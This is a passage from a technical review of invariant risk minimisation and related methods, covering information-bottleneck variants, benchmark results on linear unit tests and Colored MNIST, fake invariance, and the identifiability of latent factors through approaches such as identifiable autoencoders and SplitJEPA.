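IRM's large advantage over ERM disappears in the ten-class version, where it reached 61% test accuracy against ERM's 60%. This follows from the definition. If the invariant features are fully informative,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid X^e] = \mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi^*(X^e)],$$

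and the right side is the same function in every environment. A representation that keeps the entire input, colour included, therefore meets IRM's constraint. This is covariate shift, where ERM and IRM converge to the same predictor.

### Zero error with a shortcut

A two-variable example shows what the constraint leaves open. $X_1$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the label is $Y = X_1$, and $X_2$ agrees with $X_1$ with a probability $p_e > \tfrac12$ that changes between environments. A linear classifier predicts 1 when

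$$w_1(X_1 - \tfrac12) + w_2(X_2 - \tfrac12) \ge 0.$$

Whenever $w_1 > |w_2|$, the first term determines the sign. All such classifiers have zero error in every environment, so each is optimal in all of them and meets the constraint. Even infinitely many environments of this kind would not distinguish between these classifiers.

These classifiers differ only on inputs that never occur in training. If $X_2$ is the intensity of a colour, a new camera might produce values outside the range from 0 to 1. With $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0.5$, any $X_2$ above 1.5 makes the classifier predict 1 whatever the label is. Only a classifier with $w_2 = 0$ predicts correctly for every value of $X_2$.

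Linear regression under squared error has only one best solution, with coefficients of exactly 1 on $X_1$ and 0 on $X_2$, provided $X_2$ sometimes disagrees with $X_1$. A classifier only has to put each point on the correct side of a line, and many lines do that.

### Support overlap

The *support* of a feature is the set of values it can take. The invariant features have *support overlap* if every value they take in a new environment also occurs in some training environment, though its frequency may change.

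Ahuja and colleagues prove that this condition is hard to avoid. In their general model, the label is 1 if $w^* \cdot Z_1 \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise, and then flips with probability $q < \tfrac12$. The input is an invertible linear mixture of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. Suppose the training values of $Z_1$ are bounded and all lie at some distance from the boundary $w^* \cdot Z_1 = 0$. If new environments can contain any other values of $Z_1$, every deterministic algorithm has an error above $q$ in at least one new environment.

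The proof works by tilting the boundary slightly. Suppose $w^*$ has length 1, and every training point is at least 1 from the boundary and at most 10 from the origin. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 0.05 to $w^*$ changes each score by at most 0.5, so no training label changes. Both boundaries could therefore have produced the same data. But the tilt changes the score by 1.25 at 25 units out along the boundary, which is enough to put a point at distance 1 from the original boundary on the wrong side. In an environment made up only of such points, an algorithm that chose the wrong boundary has error $1-q$.

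This concerns worst-case guarantees, and overlap is a stricter condition than necessary. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) requires only that every linear classifier of $Z_1$ that is optimal in training is also optimal in the new environment. For example, if the new points are further from the boundary but in the same directions as before, all the candidate boundaries still classify them the same way.

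According to Ahuja and colleagues, when the invariant features overlap, ERM and IRM both succeed if the variant features overlap too, even if the solution uses them, and both fail otherwise. The theorem states overlap for each block separately, but the combinations of invariant and variant features must overlap as well. For example, if $X_2$ always equals $X_1$ in training and always differs from it in the test, both variables still take the values 0 and 1, but a classifier that uses only $X_2$ goes from 0% error to 100%.

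### Penalising information

The *information bottleneck* principle is to compress the input as much as possible while keeping what is relevant to the label. When the representation is a deterministic function of the input, its entropy measures how much information it keeps about the input. In the two-variable example with $p_e = 0.9$, $X_1$ has an entropy of 1 bit and the pair has 1.47 bits. $X_2$ also has 1 bit, but predictions from it are wrong for 10% of the labels. Among these three representations, $X_1$ therefore has the lowest entropy that allows zero error.

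Ahuja and colleagues turn this into a method called IB-IRM. It picks the predictor with the lowest output entropy among those that meet IRM's invariance constraint and keep the average risk below a threshold. IB-ERM does the same without the invariance constraint. Entropy is hard to optimise, so in practice they add a variance penalty, $\gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi)$, to the IRMv1 loss in each environment. Variance limits entropy because a Gaussian has the highest entropy for a given variance.

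To see how variance breaks the tie, recode all three variables as $\pm 1$ and take the predictor $f = aX_1 + bX_2$ with the loss $e^{-Yf}$. The margin $Yf$ is $u = a + b$ when the two inputs agree and $v = a - b$ when they don't. With $p$ for the average of $p_e$ and no invariance penalty ($\lambda = 0$), the total loss is

$$p\,(e^{-u} + \gamma u^2) + (1-p)\,(e^{-v} + \gamma v^2).$$

Both brackets have their minimum at the same point, so $u = v$ and $b = 0$ for any $p$. Without the penalty, $u$ and $v$ grow without limit, and $u$ grows faster at first because more examples increase it. The ratio $b/a$ shrinks towards zero, but only logarithmically. For $p = 0.9$, it falls to 0.1 after about $10^5$ units of training time and to 0.01 after about $10^{48}$. The derivation and these figures were worked out for this report. Ahuja and colleagues prove a similar bound, in which the ratio under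 ERM is still at least 0.09 by the time training with the penalty has reduced it to 0.001.

"Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization" proves that, for the general model, IB-ERM and IB-IRM succeed where ERM and IRM fail. The theorem requires support overlap for the invariant features, and it assumes that in training the variant features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus bounded noise. Because of that noise, the information bottleneck penalises a mixture of the two more than the invariant features alone. In linear regression with partially informative invariant features, IRM and IB-IRM succeed given enough varied environments, while ERM and IB-ERM fail. The paper therefore recommends IB-IRM when one doesn't know which case applies.

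### The linear unit tests

The work on fully informative features grew partly out of the small benchmarks in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021). Three of the five researchers had also proposed IRM. The paper presents three linear problems and a scrambled version of each, in which a fixed random rotation mixes the inputs. Each problem has by default five invariant features, five variant features and three environments with 10,000 examples each. At test time, the researchers shuffle the variant features across examples, so only a predictor that ignores them keeps its accuracy.

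- *Causes and effects* is a regression task that extends the linear model with one cause and one effect.
- *Cows and camels* has fully informative features. The background matches the animal in 95%, 97% and 99% of examples, and the animal features are 100 times smaller in scale, so using them requires large weights.
- *Small margin* is close to the Gaussian model. The invariant features separate the classes narrowly, and the variant features usually separate them widely, but in a different direction in each environment.

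IRMv1 came close to the ideal predictor only on the regression task. On cows and camels, its errors in the three environments were 43%, 50% and 42%. A classifier that uses only the background would have exactly these error rates after the shuffle, so IRMv1 apparently learned nothing about the animals.

Ahuja and colleagues later ran the tests with the bottleneck methods. These are their classification errors, against 0% to 1% for a model trained on shuffled variant features:

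| Test | Environments | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows and camels | 3 | 42% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Cows and camels | 6 | 37% | 46% | 2% | 43% |
| Cows and camels, scrambled | 3 | 45% | 45% | 0% | 6% |
| Cows and camels, scrambled | 6 | 46% | 46% | 2% | 45% |
| Small margin | 3 | 48% | 48% | 49% | 48% |
| Small margin | 6 | 33% | 14% | 26% | 19% |

The bottleneck solved the cows and camels test. IRM improved on the small-margin test once there were six environments, one more than the number of variant features, as the Gaussian theory predicts. IB-IRM's failure on cows and camels with six environments is harder to explain. Tuning is a plausible cause, because the theorem covers exact solutions, while the practical method has two penalty weights to set from 20 random trials.

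Some later papers omitted or altered tests. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) skips the regression task because its label noise varies between environments, which changes the distribution of the label given the invariant features. IRM tolerates this variation in noise. Wang and colleagues altered the small-margin test before trying ISR-Cov on it because the variances in the original test never change.

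On coloured digits, the two bottleneck methods did best in the fully informative version, and the two methods with IRM's penalty did best in the partially informative one:

| Version of Colored MNIST | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM | Colour uninformative in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten classes, fully informative | 60% | 61% | 72% | 72% | 99% |
| 2019, partially informative | 17% | 67% | 50% | 68% | 70% |

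In the ten-class version, the bottleneck closed less than a third of the gap to the model in the last column. IB-ERM's 50% in the 2019 version is no better than guessing. The results for that version also depended on using examples from the test environment to choose the penalty weights. When Ahuja and colleagues chose them using only training environments, all four methods fell to between 16% and 19%. In the ten-class version, the choice of validation data made little difference. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) also reports empirical support for combining IRM with a bottleneck.

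### When the shortcut is simpler than the signal

An information penalty favours the features that predict the label with the fewest bits, and these can be the shortcut. In an example from Ahuja and colleagues, the invariant features are two fair bits, and the label is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, apart from some noise. A third, variant bit copies the label with an error rate lower than the noise rate. The invariant pair has an entropy of 2 bits and the copy has 1, so a bottleneck that selects among the inputs would discard the pair. IRM's constraint prevents this because the copy's error rate changes between environments.

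Deng and Jia construct a case in which the constraint doesn't help. The invariant feature takes the values $\pm2$, $\pm3$ and $\pm4$ equally often, and its sign is the label. The variant feature is $\pm1$ in one training environment and $\pm0.5$ in the other, always with the correct sign. Both features predict the label perfectly, but the invariant one has an entropy of 2.6 bits and the variant one has 1 bit. IB-IRM selects the variant feature because its entropy is lower, and the error rises from 0% to 100% when that feature's sign reverses. In the earlier two-variable example, by contrast, $X_2$ sometimes contradicted the label in training, and those exceptions allowed the bottleneck to exclude it.

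They prove more generally that ERM, IRM and both bottleneck versions fail when the variant features perfectly separate the classes in the training data and have lower entropy than the invariant features. Perfect separation is less unusual than it sounds, because if each class has one typical background in each environment, a linear rule can probably separate the classes by background whenever there are more than twice as many variant features as environments.

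The proposed remedy is an algorithm that asks a person for labels. It first fits IB-ERM and finds the directions of the input that the fitted model uses. It then makes two copies of one example, setting those directions to a large negative value in one and a large positive value in the other, and leaving everything else unchanged. The person labels both copies. If the labels are the same, those directions don't affect the label, so the algorithm removes them and starts again.

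The method can work with a single environment. In one simulated task where the variant features had lower entropy, it made no errors, while the other methods averaged between 40% and 50% error. On the 2019 version of Colored MNIST it reached 60% accuracy, compared with 44% for IB-IRM and 20% for IRM. But someone has to label artificial inputs, and the guarantee depends on the features being mixed linearly. That doesn't hold for the pixels of a photograph, where changing the "background directions" would also change the cow.

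### Fake invariance

Chen, Zheng and colleagues, in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Fake OOD Invariance* (2024), give a causal account of variant features that slip past the constraint. With $Z_c$ for the true invariant features, they call $Z_F$ *fake invariant* if

$$Y \perp E \mid Z_c, Z_F \qquad \text{but} \qquad Y \not\perp E \mid Z_F.$$

A feature like $X_2$ in the two-variable example satisfies IRM's condition when used together with the true features, but not when used alone.

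Their causal model has three blocks of features. $Z_c$ determines the label. The label and the environment produce ordinary variant features $Z_s$, and $Z_c$ and the environment produce $Z_F$. (The equations also let $Z_F$ influence $Z_c$, which makes them circular.) The constraint excludes $Z_s$, which carries extra but unstable information about the label, while allowing $Z_F$, which adds no information about the label once $Z_c$ is known.

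Fake invariance covers two different problems, which Chen and colleagues merge by attributing it to a shortage of environments. No number of environments exposes $X_2$. In the Gaussian model with means $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$, the feature $h = 2Z_{2,1} + Z_{2,2}$ satisfies the condition even on its own, but a suitable third environment exposes it. This feature is also a counterexample to an inequality in their paper, which would imply that no function of the variant features can satisfy the condition alone if the full set fails it.

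They also argue that a bottleneck can't remove fake invariance. They criticise *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (2021), whose method, IIB, prefers the invariant features that carry the least information about the input. They prove that some representation containing part of $Z_F$ has a penalty no higher than that of $Z_c$ and $Z_F$ together, but their argument requires a comparison with $Z_c$ alone. Deng and Jia's example is better evidence that a bottleneck can fail.

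The proposed remedy is a small network $s$ that gives each learned feature in $h(X)$ a weight between 0 and 1. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(s \odot h(X),\, Y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ell((1-s) \odot h(X),\, Y)\big],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature and $\lambda$ is now the weight on the second term. The selected features should predict the label well and the rejected ones badly. Training alternates between this selector and the invariant learner.

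In the two-variable example, minimising this loss keeps the shortcut. Under cross-entropy with $p = 0.9$, selecting $X_1$ alone gives $-0.33\lambda$, because the rejected $X_2$ still predicts the label fairly well, while selecting both gives a lower loss of $-0.69\lambda$. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that selecting everything is a possible solution, and suggest an extra term that rewards shared information between the selected and rejected features. In this example the term works only if its weight exceeds $\lambda$, and the loss they give for practical use leaves it out.

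The tests combined ten-class coloured digits with photographs of objects. Colour represents $Z_F$ and the photograph represents $Z_s$. One baseline, InvRat, trains features until knowing the environment no longer helps predict the label, and IIB adds a bottleneck to InvRat.

| Method | Test accuracy, colour shifts | Test accuracy, both shift |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 13.8% | 10.1% |
| IRM | 53.4% | 50.1% |
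| IRM with bottleneck | 70.4% | 59.7% |
| InvRat | 65.8% | 60.9% |
| InvRat with selector | 69.2% | 64.4% |
| IIB | 69.4% | 66.2% |
| IIB with selector | 70.5% | 68.4% |

These figures conflict with the claim that a bottleneck does nothing against fake invariance. When only colour shifted, the bottleneck raised accuracy by 17 points for IRM and nearly 4 for InvRat, while the selector raised it by about 1 point for IIB. On five benchmarks of natural images, the selector raised average accuracy from 61.3% to 62.9% for InvRat and from 63.4% to 64.4% for IIB. ERM averaged 61.6%.

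## Recovering separate latent factors from mixed observations

The selector at the end of the previous section keeps or drops whole coordinates of a representation, so it only helps if invariant and variant features already occupy different coordinates. In a photograph they don't, because any pixel can depend on both the animal and the scene. The factors behind the photograph are *latent*, meaning the dataset has no column for shape or background. Separating them is hard, and more photographs of the same kind don't make it easier.

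### Two Gaussian factors and their rotations

Take two independent standard Gaussian factors, $Z_1$ for shape and $Z_2$ for background. Their joint density is proportional to $e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}$, which depends only on the distance from the origin, so a rotation leaves it unchanged. Rotating by 45 degrees gives

$$U_1 = \frac{Z_1 - Z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad U_2 = \frac{Z_1 + Z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

These are again independent standard Gaussians, although each is half shape and half background. If a camera computes the picture as $X = f(Z_1, Z_2)$, then one can equally well write $X$ as a function of $U_1$ and $U_2$, by rotating back first and then applying $f$. The two descriptions give every picture the same probability. No method that uses only the pictures can tell which axes are the true ones, however many pictures and however much computing time it has. (The computational barrier described earlier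 is different, because there the data do determine the answer.)

For linear mixtures, this is a peculiarity of Gaussians. Independent component analysis, a classical method, recovers independent factors from a linear mixture if they are not Gaussian. But Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence no longer determines the factors when the mixing is nonlinear. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove a version that shows how bad the mixing can be. For any two or more independent factors with a density, there are infinitely many invertible maps $f$ such that

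- $f(Z)$ has the same distribution as $Z$, and
- $\partial f_i/\partial z_j \neq 0$ almost everywhere for all $i$ and $j$, so every new coordinate depends on every factor.

For two factors that are uniform between 0 and 1, one such map turns each into a standard Gaussian by matching quantiles, rotates the pair by 45 degrees and turns the results back into uniform variables. Raising the first factor from 0.5 to 0.9 while the second stays at 0.5 then moves both new coordinates from 0.5 to 0.82.

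The theorem concerns arbitrary data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that the theorem ignores, and that some models may have built-in preferences, called *inductive biases*, that lead them to the right axes. The theorem also concerns inputs alone, while IRM has labels and a record of the environments. It therefore leaves open whether IRM can separate the factors, but the separation would have to come from this extra information or from an inductive bias that happens to suit the data.

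### How far inductive biases go

Locatello and colleagues tested how well the biases of existing methods happen to match the true factors. They used *variational autoencoders*, in which an encoder network turns an input into a probability distribution over a few coordinates and a decoder network reconstructs the input from a sample. A penalty pulls the coordinates towards a fixed distribution, usually independent standard Gaussians. They trained 12,600 models using six methods that add further pressure towards independent coordinates, each with six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven datasets of simple images. They knew the true factors and scored every model on six measures of disentanglement.

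The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed explained the remaining 41%. Runs with a bad setting often scored higher than runs with a good setting because they had a better seed.

Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to recognise good models without knowing the true factors. Reconstruction error and similar quantities showed no clear relation to disentanglement. Settings that scored well on one dataset did at least as well as randomly chosen ones in 80.7% of trials on the same dataset with a new seed, where chance is about 50%. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the disentanglement measure also changed.

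The penalties used to enforce independence made the sampled coordinates less correlated, as intended. But people normally use the mean of the encoder's distribution as the representation, and for most methods the coordinates of the mean became more correlated as the penalty grew.

Higher disentanglement scores didn't reliably reduce the number of labelled examples needed for a later prediction task either. The researchers caution that this is weak evidence against disentanglement itself, since few of the models achieved it.

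### What a second environment adds

Let the two observed inputs be the rotated factors, $X_1 = U_1$ and $X_2 = U_2$. In the first environment both factors have variance 1. In the second, shape still has variance 1 but background has variance 4. The covariance matrices of the inputs are

$$\Sigma_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & -1.5 \\ -1.5 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

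The first matrix is the same for every rotation, so it cannot distinguish between them. The second has eigenvalue 1 in the direction $(1, 1)$ and eigenvalue 4 in the direction $(-1, 1)$. Together, the two environments show that $X_1 + X_2$ is a multiple of shape and $X_2 - X_1$ is a multiple of background, which unlimited data from one environment could not establish.

The same approach works for any invertible linear mixture $X = AZ$ of independent factors. The eigenvectors of $\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{-1}$ are the columns of $A$, and the eigenvalues are the ratios by which the factors' variances changed. If all the ratios differ, only the order, sign and scale of the factors remain unknown. ISR-Cov, the subspace method for Gaussian features, uses the same kind of comparison.

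The ratios don't show which factors are invariant in IRM's sense, because that depends on how each factor relates to the label. In the earlier hospital example, exposure to the toxin was more common in one hospital than in the other, but its relation to illness was the same in both. Environments can reveal the axes, but deciding which axes to keep still requires the labels.

The method breaks down in at least three situations.

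If the variance of both factors rises from 1 to 4, then $\Sigma_2 = 4\Sigma_1$. Both variances change by the same ratio, so every rotation fits the data as well as before. Adding environments helps only if one of them changes the factors' variances by different ratios.

If lighting is a third factor with variance 1 in both environments, the variance ratios between environments are 1 for shape, 4 for background and 1 for lighting. Background can still be separated, but shape and lighting share a ratio, so the data determine them only up to a rotation of the pair. This is harmless if lighting carries no information about the label. If it does, and its relation to the label happens to be the same in both environments, a classifier will use it and may fail when the lighting changes.

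A method that assumes independent factors can recover the wrong ones when one factor influences another. Suppose a variant factor $V$, with variance 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second, influences the factor that matters, $S = V + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ has variance 1 and is independent of $V$. The pair $V$ and $S - V$ is independent in both environments and describes the data just as well as $V$ and $S$, so the method returns $S - V$ instead of $S$. If the label is $S$ plus noise, the best slope on $S - V$ is 1 in both environments, which satisfies IRM's constraint. But the prediction then omits $V$, which adds 1 to the squared error in the first environment and 4 in the second. More environments that change only the variance of $V$ would not reveal the mistake.

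### The identifiable variational autoencoder

Khemakhem and colleagues extended the idea to nonlinear mixtures in 2020. Their *identifiable variational autoencoder* adds an observed variable $U$, such as the environment or the class label, to the model:

$$p(X, Z \mid U) = p(X \mid Z)\,\prod_i p(Z_i \mid U).$$

The input is $X = f(Z)$ plus independent noise, where $f$ is nonlinear, never maps two sets of factors to the same point and doesn't depend on $U$. The factors are independent *given* $U$, and each follows an exponential family, which means that

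$$\log p(z_i \mid u) = \sum_j T_{ij}(z_i)\,\lambda_{ij}(u) + \text{a term in } z_i \text{ alone} + \text{a term in } u \text{ alone}.$$

For a Gaussian factor, the statistics $T_{ij}$ are $z_i$ and $z_i^2$. In the example above, $U$ is the environment, and the coefficient on the squared background factor changes from $-\tfrac12$ to $-\tfrac18$.

Under further conditions, the distribution of $X$ given $U$ determines the factors up to their order and a simple transformation of each one. So the method might return background before shape and on a distorted scale, but not a blend of the two. One of these conditions must be that $U$ changes the factors in sufficiently different ways, because the failed case where both variances rise from 1 to 4 also has the form above.

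### A nonlinear causal version of IRM

The identifiable autoencoder excludes factors that cause one another within an environment. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* removes this restriction and aims at the guarantee that Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove, generalisation to unseen environments with nonlinear representations. The method has three steps:

1. Train an identifiable autoencoder in which $U$ consists of both the label and the environment. Its prior $p(Z \mid Y, E)$ belongs to a general exponential family that can include dependence between factors.
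2. Find out which of the recovered factors are direct causes of the label.
3. Train a classifier on those factors only.

This replaces IRM's nested optimisation with two separate problems, learning the representation and then learning the classifier. It also makes the assumptions explicit. The causal graph has no cycles and no unobserved common causes. Every factor depends on the label, the environment or both. The environment and the label affect the input only through the factors, so a new camera that changes how shape turns into pixels either counts as a change in a factor or violates the assumption. The label's expected value given its direct causes is the same in every environment.

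The paper claims that under these assumptions and further conditions on the prior, the data determine the factors up to simple transformations, and that the direct causes can then be found. The further conditions matter because the prior is so flexible. A general exponential family includes Gaussians with any covariance matrix, and every invertible linear map turns one such Gaussian into another. The prior therefore allows both of the pairs from above, $(V, S)$ and $(V, S-V)$. Letting the factors depend on one another isn't enough to fix the axes, so the theorem also needs restrictions on the prior or on how it varies.

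Some evidence also suggests that the assumptions fail in practice. *Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning for Disentangling Cellular Heterogeneity* (Aliee, Kapl and colleagues, 2023) applies the model to gene activity in single cells, where the environments include different laboratories and donors. It reports that noise from the environment still affected the model's latent factors. The paper's own model splits the factors into two blocks in advance. The invariant block's prior depends on biological information such as cell type or disease, while the other block's prior depends only on the environment. This needs more annotation and assumes that the two blocks are independent given that information.

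### Recovering a block instead of each factor

IRM only requires recovering the invariant block as a whole, not each factor separately, because a flexible enough classifier can undo any invertible mixing within that block. If the mixing is only a rotation, a linear classifier can undo it.

Hua and colleagues build on earlier work on paired views, in which each pair of observations has the same *content* but may differ in *style*. Under suitable conditions, the pairs determine the content up to an invertible map within the content block.

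| Result | Information besides the inputs | Assumption about the factors | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable autoencoder | environment or label | independent given that information | order, and a transformation of each factor |
| *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* | environment and label | general exponential family, links allowed | simple transformations |
| Paired views | pairs with the same content | style varies within pairs | any invertible map within the content |
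| SplitJEPA | two kinds of pairs | standard Gaussian | a rotation within each block |

The choice of pairs determines which features a method treats as invariant, but a feature shared within each pair may not be invariant in IRM's sense. For example, two photographs of one cow in one field, taken at noon and at dusk, share both the cow and the grass. A method trained on such pairs would put the grass in the content block, where it can still act as a shortcut.

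### SplitJEPA

SplitJEPA recovers both the invariant block $z_H$ and the variant block $z_L$ of the latent vector $z = (z_H, z_L)$ without reconstructing the input. It is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, which learns by predicting one observation's representation from another's. Its theory uses two kinds of pairs of observations.

In a *predictive pair*, the latent state drifts:

$$z^{(2)} = \rho\, z^{(1)} + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\epsilon,$$

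where $z^{(1)}$ and $\epsilon$ are independent standard Gaussian vectors and $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. In an *invariant pair*, $z_H$ is identical in the two observations and $z_L$ may differ.

Training on the predictive pairs removes nonlinear mixing. It minimises the distance between the representations of the two observations in a pair, while keeping all coordinates uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. Two candidates for a coordinate are $z$ itself and the nonlinear $(z^2-1)/\sqrt2$. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, but their correlations across a pair are $\rho$ and $\rho^2$ respectively. With $\rho = 0.5$, the loss is 0.5 for the linear coordinate and 0.75 for the nonlinear one. Every nonlinear component lowers the correlation in this way, so the best representation is linear, $r = Qz$, where $Q$ is a rotation (possibly with a reflection). This leaves the same ambiguity as with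 the two Gaussian factors.

The invariant pairs resolve the part of the ambiguity that matters, which is the mixing between $z_H$ and $z_L$. Let the first block of the representation be $r_H = A_{11}z_H + A_{12}z_L$. Within an invariant pair, $r_H$ changes by $A_{12}\,\Delta z_L$. If training makes $r_H$ agree within every pair, and the changes $\Delta z_L$ span every direction of the variant block, then $A_{12} = 0$. Because $Q$ is orthogonal, the variant block can't contain any of $z_H$ either.

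The exact requirement is that the matrix $\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_L\,\Delta z_L^\top]$ has no zero eigenvalue. Some pairs can change only the viewpoint and others only the lighting. The requirement rules out the case mentioned at the start, where the two always change in a fixed combination.

When $r_H$ agrees only approximately, with mean squared disagreement $\varepsilon$, Hua and colleagues show that

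$$\|A_{12}\| \le \sqrt{\varepsilon/\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the smallest eigenvalue of that matrix. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\mu = 1$, the leak is at most 0.1. With $\mu = 0.01$ the bound is 1, which for one factor in each block permits complete mixing. Even a small leak isn't safe against large shifts: in the linear model with one cause and one effect, a leak of 0.1 was enough to produce arbitrarily bad predictions.

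The theorem also takes the number of factors in each block as given, and it needs the Gaussian drift to hold exactly.

### Experiments with SplitJEPA

The synthetic test has four invariant and four variant factors, which a four-layer nonlinear function mixes into the observations. Hua and colleagues first trained an encoder on predictive pairs and froze it, then used 30,000 invariant pairs to find the directions in which the representation didn't change. The baselines used the same encoder with either no invariant pairs (an earlier method, LeJEPA) or randomly matched pairs. The table also includes a harder version, where a rotation mixes the two blocks thoroughly before the nonlinear step. $R^2$ is the share of variance in the invariant factors that a linear function of the invariant block explains.

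| Method | Invariant $R^2$ | Leak $\lVert A_{12}\rVert$ | Invariant $R^2$, rotated | Leak, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA | 0.961 | 0.33 | 0.678 | 1.09 |
| Randomly matched pairs | 0.713 | 1.06 | 0.660 | 1.12 |
| SplitJEPA | 0.998 | 0.003 | 0.977 | 0.006 |

For every method, the whole representation explained about 99.8% of the variance in all the factors in the first version and 97.7% in the second, so the methods differ only in how they arrange the information. LeJEPA's good result in the first version is odd, because a random rotation would give an $R^2$ of about 0.5. Presumably the mixing in that version was mild enough for the encoder to stay close to the original axes. The rotated version is therefore the better test, and SplitJEPA's advantage is much larger there.

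Stronger nonlinear mixing weakens the first step. In the original version, quadrupling the mixing strength reduced the share of variance explained by the whole representation from 99.8% to 87.7% and raised the leak from 0.003 to 0.14. These figures come from a single run at each strength.

The second set of experiments used a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube to a goal or picks it up and carries it there. Invariant pairs came from two cameras that filmed the same moment, and from different runs of the same task at roughly the same stage. A policy then learned to imitate 800 successful runs per task, using different representations as input. These are the success rates for pushing, where success means that the cube came within 10 cm of the goal:

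| Input to the policy | Training conditions | Camera turned 10° | Dimmer light | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 98.0% | 12.8% | 98.3% | 12.7% |
| R3M, a pretrained visual model | 97.7% | 48.0% | 90.7% | 25.8% |
| LeJEPA | 67.3% | 25.0% | 31.0% | 28.7% |
| SplitJEPA, invariant block | 99.3% | 71.5% | 99.7% | 64.5% |
| SplitJEPA, both blocks | 99.3% | 75.3% | 98.3% | 70.2% |

Picking was harder. With the invariant block, success fell from 45% in training conditions to 28% under both changes, while with R3M it fell from 32% to 10%.

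In the last two rows of the table, the policy that kept both blocks did about as well as the one that kept only the invariant block, and slightly better when the camera moved. These results count against the simplest explanation, that robustness comes from discarding the variant block. Without training on invariant pairs, success under both changes fell from 64.5% to 15.7% for the invariant block and from 70.2% to 6.5% for both blocks, so this training seems to have improved the representation as a whole. The pairs also included a second camera angle, so a moved camera was not an entirely new kind of change.

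The blocks specialised to some extent. Changing the camera moved the variant block 14 times as much as the invariant block in the pushing task and 8.4 times as much in the picking task, when movement is measured relative to the difference between random observations.

### Condition labels instead of pairs

Matched pairs are often unavailable. Measuring gene activity in a cell destroys it, for example, so nobody can observe the same cell with and without a drug. Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations*, propose a variational method, DisCoVR, that needs only a condition label on every observation, such as the patient or the treatment. One encoder computes an invariant representation $z$ from the input $x$. Another computes a condition-specific representation $w$ from the input and its label $y$. Leaving out the usual penalties that keep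 $z$ and $w$ close to their priors, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(x \mid z)] + \mathbb{E}[\log p(x \mid z, w)] - \mathbb{E}[\log g(y \mid z)].$$

The first term rewards reconstruction from $z$ alone, which stops $z$ from losing all information about the input. The second rewards reconstruction from both. In the third, a classifier $g$ learns to predict the condition from $z$, and the encoder learns to make $g$ fail.

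If the condition is the environment, the third term enforces marginal matching, so in the hospital example it would tend to remove information about toxin exposure from $z$.

One of the tests sets $x = z + w$, where $z$ and $w$ are standard Gaussian and the label indicates whether $w$ is positive. No method can recover $z$ from $x$, because the best estimate, $x/2$, leaves half the variance of $z$ unexplained. A method can, however, correctly estimate the distribution of $z$ given $x$. DisCoVR's error on this distribution, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, was 0.17, and the best competitor's was 1.77. For $w$ the errors were 10.1 and 12.9, so all the methods were far off.

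Slavutsky and colleagues also prove that an idealised version of the training game has a unique solution. This is weaker than identifiability, because a unique solution can still differ from the true factors.

An algorithm can also create the environments. Wang, Yue and colleagues, in *Self-Supervised Learning Disentangled Group Representation as Feature*, repeatedly split unlabelled images into the two groups on which the training loss differs most, then apply the IRMv1 penalty across the groups. The method raised one disentanglement score from 0.88 to 0.92 on coloured digits, and from 0.54 to 0.57 on images of simple 3D objects. It doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because it also trains on altered copies of each image, which specify some of the changes to ignore.

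### When the factors are correlated

Most of this theory assumes that the factors are independent, at least once the environment or label is known. Shortcuts violate that assumption in the training data, since grass predicts "cow" only because it correlates with a cow's shape.

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, use body height and foot length as their example of correlated factors. They prove that an autoencoder whose prior has independent coordinates can match the data distribution perfectly only if its coordinates mix the factors. If height had one coordinate and foot length another, the model would generate tall people with tiny feet more often than they occur in the data. When height and foot length have variance 1 and correlation 0.8, their sum and difference are uncorrelated, so "overall size" and "foot size relative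 to height" fit the prior better than the true factors do.

They used the same six unsupervised methods as Locatello and colleagues to train 2,880 models on images in which one pair of factors was correlated. An entanglement score measures how hard it is to separate two factors using the learned coordinates. The correlated pair's score is best compared with those of uncorrelated pairs in the same models, because the score is not a percentage of shared information.

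| Dataset and correlated pair | Strong correlation | Medium | Weak | None | Other pairs, strong correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D shapes: size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 2D shapes: orientation and position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Robot arm: two joints | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The effect is large in the first dataset and modest in the other two. In the model they examined most closely, which came from the first dataset, one coordinate followed the line along which size and angle increase together, and another followed the deviation from that line, like the sum and difference above. The model could still reconstruct combinations that never occurred in training, such as a large object at a small angle. So it had encoded information about both factors, but each coordinate mixed the two.

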